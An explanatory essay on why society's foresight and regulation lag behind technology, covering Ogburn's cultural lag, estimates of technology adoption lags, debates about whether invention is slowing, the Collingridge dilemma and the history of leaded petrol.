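# The gap between the pace of technological invention and society's capacity to anticipate its consequences

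## What is the gap between technology and society's foresight?

People usually begin using a technology before anyone knows all its effects, and the laws, agencies and habits around it tend to change later still. The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn introduced the best-known term for this later adjustment, cultural lag, in 1922. It refers to the time between a change in material technology and the adjustment of the laws, customs and institutions that depend on it. A later, related idea is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law and regulation can adapt to it. Another is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, which is that people can easily change a technology early on, when they do not know its effects, but find it hard to change once they do.

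### Ogburn's case: accidents at work

In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, Ogburn (1922) argued that before machine industry, Americans worked mostly with simple tools on farms and in small shops, and accidents were few. When someone was hurt, courts applying the common law of negligence looked for the person at fault. For example, if a man let a vicious bull loose and it gored a neighbour, the neighbour could sue. Ogburn thought this approach suited the conditions tolerably well.

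Railways and powered machines caused many more accidents, but judges still looked for an individual to blame. They also allowed employers three strong defences, in cases that began in England in 1837 and in the United States in 1841. A worker who took a job accepted its ordinary dangers, and he had no claim if his own carelessness had contributed to the injury or a fellow employee had caused it. State legislatures later softened these rules, but many injured workers still went uncompensated. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received no money, not even for medical bills.

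Workmen's compensation eventually replaced this system. It pays an injured worker according to the injury, without a lawsuit, and puts much of the cost on the industry. Germany had it in 1884. American courts struck down early acts from Maryland (1902), Montana (1909) and New York (1910). Compensation acts then spread quickly and were in force in five states by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. Ogburn dated the American adjustment to about 1915.

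He had more difficulty dating when the need arose, because he had no accident statistics for the early years. He took a death rate from 1913, about one per thousand men in the relevant occupations, and applied it to the 3.5 million men who held such jobs in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths in the year and about 100,000 injuries that kept a man from work for four weeks or more. He reasoned that even half as many would have justified compensation laws. He therefore concluded that the need arose between 1850 and 1870 and estimated the lag at "about a half-century".

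The end date of that interval is fairly certain, but the start date is less so. Taken literally, the dates allow anything from 45 to 65 years. The choice of 1870 as a starting point also partly reflects the available records, since that was the first year for which the census had comparable figures on occupations.

### Why the delay should happen

Ogburn divided culture, meaning everything people inherit socially, into two parts. Material culture consists of houses, factories, machines, raw materials and goods. The rest is knowledge, belief, law, custom and institutions, and he called the part of it that fits people to their material conditions "adaptive culture". Rules for handling a machine are wholly adaptive. The family is only partly adaptive, because it had to change when work moved into factories, but affection between its members does not depend much on machinery.

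Material culture accumulates because the knowledge of how to make an object passes to the next generation even after the object wears out, and new kinds of object appear faster than old kinds drop out of use. An invention is mostly a new combination of existing things. Ogburn thought the steamboat was very likely to follow once the boat and the steam engine existed. He and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) counts 148 of them. Ogburn and Thomas took the list as evidence that the existing stock of knowledge matters more than any single inventor. If so, a larger stock should yield more inventions, since going from ten elements to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

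Ogburn compared the growth of material culture to compound interest, but he qualified the comparison heavily. Some knowledge disappears, he noted, and because inventions differ enormously in importance, he expected growth in jumps, with a burst of change after something like steam power. His theory depended on the contrast with religion and family organisation, which did not seem to him to accumulate in the same way. He therefore concluded that most modern changes start in material culture and force changes elsewhere.

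Ogburn gives several reasons why the forced changes arrive late. Sometimes nobody has yet invented the adaptation. American cities, for example, grew huge under forms of government borrowed from small towns and the states, and for a long time few new ideas appeared. Sometimes procedure is the obstacle, as when most state legislatures met only every two years. The people who need a change may also not be the ones who decide on it. Ogburn suspected that an electorate made up entirely of workers at risk would have passed compensation laws much sooner. A custom can also survive in one place because it still works in another. Americans kept felling forests without restraint partly because exploiting resources was still good business in general. Ogburn thought a broader inertia lay behind all these delays. He traced it to habit, vested interests, group approval of familiar institutions, and a tendency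 to forget unpleasant things, which makes the past look better than it was.

Only the shortage of inventions is a kind of ignorance, so the other obstacles could delay even a legislature that knew everything. Ogburn expected the lags to accumulate as invention accelerated, possibly until people removed many of them at once in a revolution.

In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of the book, the psychologist Allport called the treatment of lag brilliant but complained that the theory only described change. He argued that it is individuals who act, not culture itself. His objection fairly applies to the phrase "the law lagged", which leaves out who caused the delay and who was harmed by it.

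### Who says that something is late?

The more damaging objection is that "maladjustment" is a value judgment. To date the start of his lag, Ogburn had to decide when accidents had become so numerous that states *should* have adopted compensation laws, which no statistic can settle. An employer in 1870 who believed that workers accepted the risk along with the wage would have seen no lag.

The employers' defences pose another problem for Ogburn. Judges began changing the law in employers' favour around 1840, quite early in the railway age. Legal change therefore kept up with industry rather well by one standard and fell half a century behind by another.

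Critics have long made versions of this point. In the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham accept that parts of a culture change at different speeds and stop fitting together, but deny that this means one part is lagging behind. Whether to catch up, slow the technology down or steer it elsewhere depends on what people think a good life is. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, argued that the concept stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to take neutral measurements. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, went further and judged that the hypothesis can't be measured or falsified.

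Ogburn anticipated some of this in 1922, when he admitted that adjustment in several of his other examples often seemed to be "a matter of argument and opinion rather than a matter of fact". He also noticed that whenever someone thinks of a better arrangement, the existing one starts to look as if it is lagging behind.

Ogburn's essay "Cultural Lag as Theory" (1957) restated the idea in more general terms. In the definition Godin quotes, a lag occurs when one of two connected parts of culture changes earlier or further than the other, leaving them less well adjusted than before. The part that changes first may be "technological, economic, ideological, or anything else" (quoted in Brinkman and Brinkman, *Cultural Lag*). Ogburn gave India in the early years of Buddhism as an example of religion changing first. Technology can therefore also be the part that lags. Brinkman and Brinkman cite the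 sociologist C. Wright Mills, who thought it sometimes did because entrenched interests controlled the patents.

The restatement deals better with the charge of technological determinism than with the charge of hidden values. Comparing two parts of culture with their own earlier state is an improvement because it removes the need for an ideal of perfect adjustment, but someone still has to decide what counts as adjustment. The restatement also makes the theory easier to fit to any history, a complaint about lag theories in general that Brinkman and Brinkman quote from the literature.

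Still, calling the lag "unmeasurable" seems too strong, because researchers can date a law, count injuries and compare countries. Between 1906 and 1910 the United States had nearly twice as many fatal accidents per million people as Germany or as England and Wales, both of which had compensation laws by then. Ogburn added that late legislation alone could not explain the difference. A claim of lag is usable when it specifies the harm, the standard for judging it and the two dates. Ogburn's accident case comes close to that, but most of his other examples (the family, trade unions, representative government) do not.

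### When does the clock start?

The date a technology "arrives" depends on whether arrival means invention, innovation or diffusion. Invention is making the new thing, innovation, in the economists' sense, is bringing it to market, and diffusion is its spread among users. Godin observes that Ogburn never studied how inventions spread and did not use the word "innovation". But in 1933 Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan estimated that the median invention took 33 years to get from its origin to readiness for commerce, with a range from two years to several hundred.

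Social effects come later still, and they depend on how many people use the invention. Ogburn and his co-authors remarked in 1946 that one person driving through a city changes very little, while tens of thousands meeting at a crossroads change much more. Ogburn was hopeful about these delays, writing in a 1937 report on technological trends for the US government that inventions came into full use slowly enough "to permit time for study and planning". The delay between invention and widespread use also causes confusion, since a writer who measures from invention will find a much longer gap than one who measures from widespread use, for the same machine and the same law.

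### Not knowing, not acting, not adjusting

The word "gap" covers at least three shortfalls. The first, knowledge delay, is the time between a technology's first use and credible evidence of a particular consequence. The second, decision delay, is the time between that evidence and a binding measure that addresses the consequence. Third, the public may fail to adjust even when both the evidence and the rule exist. Ogburn's book contains an example of each, although he treated them all as lag or inertia.

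The delay in Ogburn's forestry example was partly a delay in knowledge. After the Civil War, some close observers foresaw how population and industry would grow, but they did not see what that growth would mean for the forests. An extensive conservation movement began only around 1904, at least 25 years later than Ogburn thought it should have.

Accident compensation was mostly a decision delay. Anyone near a factory could see the injuries, even if nobody was counting them nationally. Ogburn concluded that Americans were not slow because they lacked a known remedy, since Germany had one in 1884. American states took more than 25 years after that to put lasting compensation laws into force. The earlier part of his half-century is harder to classify, but it looks more like a missing invention than a refusal to act, because no country on his list had such a law before 1884.

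One subway's plan to speed up traffic illustrates society's failure to adjust. Its managers wanted passengers to board through the end doors of each car and leave through the centre doors. They had the authority to ask for this but gave up, apparently because too many people would have had to change a habit.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. Better forest surveys in the 1870s could well have led to earlier conservation, but no survey would have moved the subway passengers. Accident studies probably helped reformers win votes for compensation, but they could not stop a court from striking down the resulting act. Meeting every year lets a legislature act sooner on what its members know, but it doesn't help them learn it sooner.

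Two German-born philosophers described a different shortfall, one of imagination. Günther Anders, in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956, "The Obsolescence of Man"), argued that people had learned to make more than they could picture or feel. His main example was the nuclear bomb. A few people can use it to kill hundreds of thousands, but nobody can imagine or mourn that many dead. More evidence would not close this gap, because the people who use the bomb already know what it does.

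In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German original 1979), Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics could concentrate on neighbours and near consequences because human action seldom reached much further. Once the effects of technology extend across the planet and into later generations, he argued, finding out about them becomes a duty in itself. Jonas did not believe that prediction could fully catch up with technical power, so he wanted people to acknowledge how little they could foresee and act with restraint.

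## Is technology spreading faster than it used to?

Ogburn found it reassuring that inventions spread slowly. Economists have since estimated the adoption lag, which is how long countries take to begin using a new technology. It has shrunk a great deal in two centuries, so there is now less reason to be reassured. The evidence on whether people also invent faster is much more mixed.

### How to date an arrival nobody recorded

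There is no record of when most technologies arrived in most countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) therefore inferred the arrival dates of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They worked from the amount of a technology in use each year, such as the tonnage of a merchant fleet or the number of cars. In their model, use grows quickly just after arrival, when each new variety adds a lot to a small range, and later settles towards a steady trend. Leaving out the terms for national income, the relation is

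log(use) = a + bt + c × log(t − T)

where t is the year, T is the year of adoption and a is a level that differs between countries. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate, which is ten times as much five years after adoption as fifty years after. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore points to a recent arrival. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and then looked for the a and T that best fitted each of the other countries.

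The 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper estimates that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years. These are dates of best fit, not of first contact, and Nigerians had certainly seen steamships before 1959. The method also fails fairly often. For 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn kept only the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise.

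Among the technologies Comin and Hobijn studied, the lag between invention and adoption shrank by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledged that the trend can't continue in a straight line. Steamships took about a century to reach half the countries, and if the lag fell by 4.3 years a decade from 100 years in 1788, it would reach zero around 2020.

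### What goes into the average

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Across the 57 per cent of their estimates that passed the same kind of test, the average lag is 41 years and the median is 36. They estimate that the lag shrinks by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention, which would halve it roughly every 60 years.

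| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Year | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First US steamboat patent | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | First regular service | 1825 | 78 |
| Cars | Daimler's first petrol vehicle | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | General Motors prototype | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | Large turbine in Denmark | 1978 | 23 |
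| 2G mobile networks | Launch in Finland | 1991 | 8 |
| 4G mobile networks | Launch in Norway | 2009 | 2 |

How fast a technology spreads depends at least as much on its type as on its date. Personal computers and electric vehicles are both dated to 1973, but computers took an average of 14 years to spread and electric vehicles took 37. Kidney transplants, which are dated to 1954 like solar cells, also took 14 years. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difference to infrastructure, because a technology that can use existing networks spreads sooner than one that needs new infrastructure, such as charging stations.

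The different starting points also exaggerate the recent speed-up. Solar power's lag is measured from work in a laboratory, while the lags for mobile networks are measured from when a company opened the service to customers. The decades that Ogburn and Gilfillan estimated for getting an invention ready for commerce would therefore count toward solar power's lag but not 4G's.

Recent technologies have not existed long enough to show long adoption lags. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that had not adopted it by then are missing. This limit probably explains little of the decline in lags among nineteenth-century inventions, which have had plenty of time to show long ones. But it casts doubt on the much steeper decline of 5.7 per cent a year that Fink and colleagues report for inventions after 1990, an estimate based on three generations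 of mobile network.

A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't mean that it is widely used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. In the WIPO estimates, developing economies use the average technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, although for 4G the figure is 135 per cent. An early arrival date can therefore mislead readers about how soon a society has to cope with a technology's effects.

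### A gap can widen without anyone slowing down

Suppose a government always takes ten years from the invention of a technology to produce a working set of rules. If the technology takes forty years to arrive, the rules are ready thirty years early. If it takes ten, they are ready just in time. If it takes two, as 4G did on average, people use it for eight years without rules. If the arrival time fell from forty years to ten, a government that doubled its speed would still lose ground, because it would need five of the ten years, or half the time available, instead of a quarter.

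Work on rules often begins only after a technology has hurt people, as with industrial accidents, rather than at its invention. In those cases, the lag between invention and adoption matters less than how fast use grows during deliberation. If deliberation takes ten years, use that doubles every five years grows fourfold in that time, while use that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, so the same delay leaves many more people exposed.

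Faster spread between countries also removes a source of warning. According to WIPO, advanced economies historically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, so later adopters could, in principle, learn from earlier adopters' accidents. No country has that advantage when a product reaches most of them in the same year.

The time a technology takes to spread sometimes includes the time regulators take to respond to it. Genetically modified crops, for example, take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Some of the difference in speed between technologies therefore comes from whether they need approval first.

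### Are people inventing faster?

Ogburn expected invention to accelerate as existing inventions accumulated. To test that, it helps to distinguish how fast technologies are invented, how fast they spread, and how fast they improve after release. The adoption lags measure only how fast they spread.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines the research behind growth in various industries, products and firms. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity, and finds that the number of researchers rose while their productivity fell sharply in every case it examined. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

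The chip example is strictly about the cost of improvement. Companies kept doubling the density of chips by hiring many more researchers. The doubling matters more to a legislature trying to keep up with computers than what companies spent on researchers to achieve it. Research productivity can therefore fall while the pace of change holds steady or even rises, as long as someone pays for the extra researchers.

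Critics have also questioned how research productivity is measured. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the dispute is about whether a constant research effort should produce a constant percentage gain. If a field's yield rises from 50 to 100 bushels and then from 100 to 200, it doubles both times, but the second increase adds twice as much grain. Research productivity therefore appears to hold up better when gains are measured in bushels rather than percentages.

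Two recent replies use data on individual American firms. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed patenting over 45 years and found that firms obtained more patents per unit of research input, while the growth that remained after they accounted for patents declined. This counts against Bloom and colleagues only if a patent represents about as much of an idea as it used to, which is hard to establish. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports rising returns to research but infers that innovations become obsolete sooner. If that inference is right, regulators may see products turn over faster even while the economy grows slowly.

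### The dispute over disruptive science

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure whether new work breaks with the old. Their index looks at what later authors cite. Let A be the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. The index is

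(A − B) / (A + B + C)

and runs from −1, for work that consolidates earlier research, to 1, for work that displaces it. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents fell steeply too, from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications between 1980 and 2010. Yet the *number* of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, so the falling average mostly reflects a growing mass of other work around them.

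Both main objections follow from the formula. One is that if a database is missing a paper's references, B and C are zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it is later cited at all. Vincent Holst and colleagues in Belgium published this criticism in *Nature* in August 2026. According to The Economist, they counted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with the maximum score, checked a hundred of each, and found that 93 per cent of the papers and 98 per cent of the patents did have references. Such errors were more common in older records. Correcting them removes almost all of the decline, according to Holst's university, VUB, though the researchers do not conclude that science has become more groundbreaking.

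Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raised the other objection, that growing reference lists make C larger. The average list in *Nature* grew from 7 items per article in 1970 to 51 in 2020. With A at 60 and B at 20, for example, raising C from 20 to 120 cuts the score from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper is no less original. After adjusting for this, they found a very slight rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015. For patents, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) restored missing citations and found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

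Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that a fifth of their Belgian critics' sample was not research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which had no references to begin with. They also ran the critics' own statistical model on the original data and still found a significant decline, of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this decline is about as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel winner's.

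This decline is also only about a fifth of the one shown by the 2023 averages. The comparison is rough, because the model adjusts for other changes as well, but it suggests that some decline is real and that the original graphs greatly overstated it. The missing references may also have inflated the early counts of highly disruptive work. If so, the true number could have risen rather than stayed flat, as Park and colleagues found. This evidence does not establish that invention in general has sped up or slowed down. Fields differ, and several studies that Park and colleagues cite find that disruptiveness is increasing in young ones, including AI.

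### The three speeds in AI

Patent counts are the most direct measure of the speed of invention in AI. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that newly published patent families (groups of filings for the same invention) in generative AI grew more in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the preceding decade. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. Companies also patent for strategic reasons, so the count probably overstates the growth in distinct ideas.

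According to WIPO, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Fink and colleagues note that the American share of its traffic fell from more than 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent within a month. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion for September 2026.

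The comparison with the telegraph is somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT's adoption is measured from its release and its users already had the phones, computers and connections they needed. Weekly user counts also include both people who ask one question and people who rely on the system all day.

AI computing capacity grows both through diffusion, as companies buy more chips, and through improvement, as each chip does more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

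Test scores measure how much a technology improves after release. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. One test can't measure general ability, but an eight-month safety study of the March models would have described systems much weaker on this test than the ones people were using by the time the study was finished.

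## Why is a technology hard to control both early and late?

When technologies took decades to spread, people had more time to wait and see what they did. David Collingridge thought that waiting carried a price even then. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he warned that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The argument behind his dilemma runs as follows:

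1. People need good evidence of harm to justify controlling a technology.
2. While the technology is new, they cannot have enough of that evidence.
3. They get it only after the technology has come into wide use.
4. By then, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Control is therefore cheap when nobody can justify it, and expensive once somebody can.

Collingridge's wording leaves open the possibility of control, and much depends on how much evidence officials need before they act. An official who allows every product until someone proves it harmful will often act late. Early ignorance is less of an obstacle for an official who demands proof of safety first, because a well-founded suspicion is enough to act on, but this approach also keeps out some harmless products.

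### Why the effects are unknown at first

Collingridge thought a technology's future depended on "a whole bundle of unknown factors" (quoted in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt, 2010). One such factor is what people will use the technology for. Engineers can test a smartphone thoroughly without learning how many people will read messages while driving, because that depends on apps and habits that don't exist yet.

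Effects are also harder to detect when a technology has few users. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no harm, but if 100 million people then use the product, it will harm 10,000 of them. A larger trial would be more likely to detect this harm, but it would not help with harms that take twenty years to appear or that occur only when many people use the technology, such as traffic jams.

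People also change their behaviour in response to a technology. When cars use less fuel per mile, driving gets cheaper and people drive more. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reports in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that the extra driving can undo up to a third of the fuel saved. An improvement that should save 30 litres might save only 20.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton had already asked the more general question of why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, notes that sociologists almost unanimously credit Merton's 1936 article with starting their debate on it. Research could remove only some of the causes Merton listed for this failure.

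| Source of surprise | What goes wrong | Could more research remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack the facts, or too many factors interact for them to work out the result | Partly: research can uncover existing facts, but not choices that people have yet to make |
| Error | People reason badly, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again | Often, if someone checks the assumption |
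| Immediate interest | People want the intended result so much that they ignore other results | Seldom, because they have little wish to look |
| Basic values | People do what their values require, whatever follows | No |
| Public prediction | People hear a forecast and change what they do | No, and more forecasts could make it worse |

Mica describes all of these as cognitive limits on anticipation. That label fits interest rather poorly, because people with a strong interest may have access to the facts but not want them.

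### How leaded petrol became hard to remove

Collingridge used lead in petrol to explain entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to change because investment, habits, interests and other technologies come to depend on it. The additive, tetraethyl lead, prevented engine knock, which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Knock limits how far an engine can compress its fuel and air, and higher compression gets more work from the same fuel. In an idealised textbook engine, raising the compression ratio from 4 to 8 increases efficiency from 43 to 56 per cent. Kovarik (1994) notes in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that people have long regarded the additive as a turning point in the development of high-compression engines.

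Carmakers designed engines that needed better fuel, and refiners used lead to produce it. A government that suddenly banned lead would have left many drivers with petrol that made their cars knock. It could have asked carmakers for lower-compression engines, which burn more fuel, or refiners to process the petrol further, which takes more equipment and crude oil. Every year of delay added cars and refineries designed around lead.

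Companies also had a stake in leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil, which had close financial ties, set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to make the lead additive. The companies kept the word "lead" out of the additive's name and sales literature.

Scientists warned about the danger of leaded petrol before it went on sale. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. When the surgeon general asked about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. In October 1924 five workers from one New Jersey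 plant died within about a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the harm.

Henderson was right but could not have proved it at the time. Doctors knew that lead accumulates in the body and that the concentrated additive had killed factory workers, but nobody had measured what decades of exhaust would do to children. General Motors paid for animal experiments at the US Bureau of Mines, on condition that the Ethyl Corporation could approve the reports. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the experiments used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

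For several decades after that, according to Needleman and Gee, there was almost no independent research on lead. Outside scientists showed only in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Genus and Stirling call the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken safe limit. Much of the ignorance therefore persisted because few people were studying lead.

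Leaded gasoline fits what Collingridge said about late control much better than what he said about early ignorance. Refiners could have used an alcohol additive that worked equally well and that experts judged cleaner. But the government's expert committee did not investigate alternatives, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the 1920s conflict. Comparing the two additives would have required much less foresight than predicting fifty years of lead pollution.

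According to Needleman and Gee, lead emissions from petrol peaked in the mid-1970s at roughly 200,000 tonnes a year in both the United States and Europe. Governments then phased out leaded petrol, nearly all of them by 2012, and lead levels in children's blood fell quickly. Late control worked, but it could not reverse most of the damage to children already exposed, and a lot of the lead is still in the soil.

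A technology can become entrenched even when companies hide nothing. Electricity planners, for example, forecast demand generously because a shortage seems worse to them than a surplus. They build more power stations, consumers get used to plentiful supply, and demand grows, which seems to confirm the forecast. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Competition can also entrench a technology when rivals all race to improve one design and nobody tries another. Collingridge also studied high-rise buildings, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and concluded that long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure make a mistaken decision slow and expensive to correct.

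### Which risks have people managed well?

Parson argues that experience refutes the strong version of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. He accepts that people often lack either the knowledge or the power to control a technology, but he finds three types of risk that industrial democracies have managed fairly well.

One consists of familiar harms from new technologies. If a factory using an entirely new process burns fuel, regulators already know a good deal about the smoke. As he puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Control still tends to come late, because governments usually let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they make anyone clean them up. He calls this a success only if nature is resilient enough to recover in the meantime.

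Another type involves complex systems, such as airlines and nuclear power stations, in which a failure is unlikely but could be disastrous. Engineers can't foresee every way a reactor might fail, so they add several safeguards that can work without anyone predicting what will start the emergency. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred emergencies, and for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together once in a million emergencies. It also helps that a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, and that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

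Fatal airline accidents were still in long-term decline when Parson wrote. He expected knowledge of a system to be weakest just after a major change to it, and the case of Boeing's 737 MAX later supported his view. Boeing gave the aircraft new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

He also defends the safety record of nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. For Fukushima in 2011, the projected number of deaths among the public is close to zero, although by his count the evacuation led to roughly fifty deaths among ill and elderly people. Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 later cancer deaths.

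Air pollution from American coal power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. Parson concludes that the United States could replace its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, have up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. This somewhat overstates the savings, because on his own figures three such disasters would kill about 12,100 people, about 1,100 fewer than coal did. If he had used an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths per disaster, which he mentions in a note, two disasters a year would have killed more people than coal. The comparison still strongly favours nuclear power as countries have actually run it.

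Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, whereas Parson counts it as a success. They differ partly because Parson mostly counts deaths, while Collingridge also asked what it would cost to change course if building the reactors proved to be a mistake. A safe reactor can be just as expensive to abandon as a dangerous one. Parson excludes two nuclear risks from that success, the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of material for weapons.

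The remaining type is scientific research that some experts feared could end in catastrophe. His examples are early recombinant DNA research, experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle collisions that might conceivably have destroyed the Earth. Experts couldn't agree on how likely a disaster was, but the work was fairly easy to control because governments funded much of it and the researchers belonged to small, close-knit communities.

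The DNA and collider research went ahead without catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the experts judged the risk correctly. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, humanity would still have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. Parson accepts that people may have been lucky.

### Which risks are harder?

According to Parson, most of the bitterest environmental disputes since the 1950s began when scientists discovered a new way for something already in wide use to do harm. Examples include smog from car exhaust and ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons. The new claim is uncertain at first, so scientists argue about it in good faith, and companies with something to lose join in. He therefore expects a newly discovered mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does.

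Risks that depend on social behaviour are also hard to manage. For example, if people believe that engineers can cool the planet cheaply, they may do less to cut emissions, whether or not the cooling equipment works. It's hard to justify banning a technology that does good or harm depending on its use. Controlling the users instead means monitoring many more people, which often limits their liberty, as governments have found with guns.

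The last type of technology he considers hard to control is the loosely defined kind, where one name covers many different activities, as with artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In a review of nanotechnology, the European Environment Agency uses a common definition based on size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, but notes that many others exist. A rule for everything in that range could restrict harmless products and miss dangerous particles just outside it.

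Leaded petrol doesn't fit this scheme well. Lead has been known as a poison since ancient times, so the scheme implies that it should have been easy to manage, but control took half a century. Parson could reply that the damage from low doses was a new discovery, since he allows for materials that people had thought harmless in small amounts. But then the same substance counts as both easy and hard to manage, and regulators in 1925 could not have used the scheme to tell which it would be.

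Climate change doesn't fit well either. Parson points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and he blames the continuing dispute mainly on material and ideological interests. In both cases, the strength of the opposition seems to explain more of the delay than the novelty of the harm does.

### Driverless cars as a test

The scheme works better for dividing a technology into separate problems. Parson does not discuss driverless cars, but they pose at least three. Collisions are a familiar harm, and regulators can count them from the first day on the road. Rare software failures call for safeguards like those in aviation. A company that controls the software can correct a whole fleet at once, but it can also spread a fault just as widely.

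Traffic is the hardest of these problems to predict because it depends on how people behave. If people can work or sleep in a self-driving car, they may accept longer commutes, and owners may send empty cars around the block to avoid paying for parking. Tests on a track can't show how many people will do either.

But governments may need agreed goals more than they need further knowledge. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, asks whether the difficulty is really a Collingridge dilemma or a lack of such goals. A city can decide how much road space to give to cars without forecasting driverless traffic. It could then charge for driving and raise the charge if the roads fill up. Residents who disagree about what streets are for would probably still disagree even with a perfect forecast.

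### What the dilemma takes for granted

Liebert and Schmidt argue that the dilemma rests on questionable assumptions about time, knowledge and power. It assumes that innovation moves in a line from science to product to market, with an early and a late stage that Collingridge never defined very precisely. But ideas and demands also travel back from users to researchers, so a technology can be late in one respect and early in another, as when an established fuel is used in a new type of engine.

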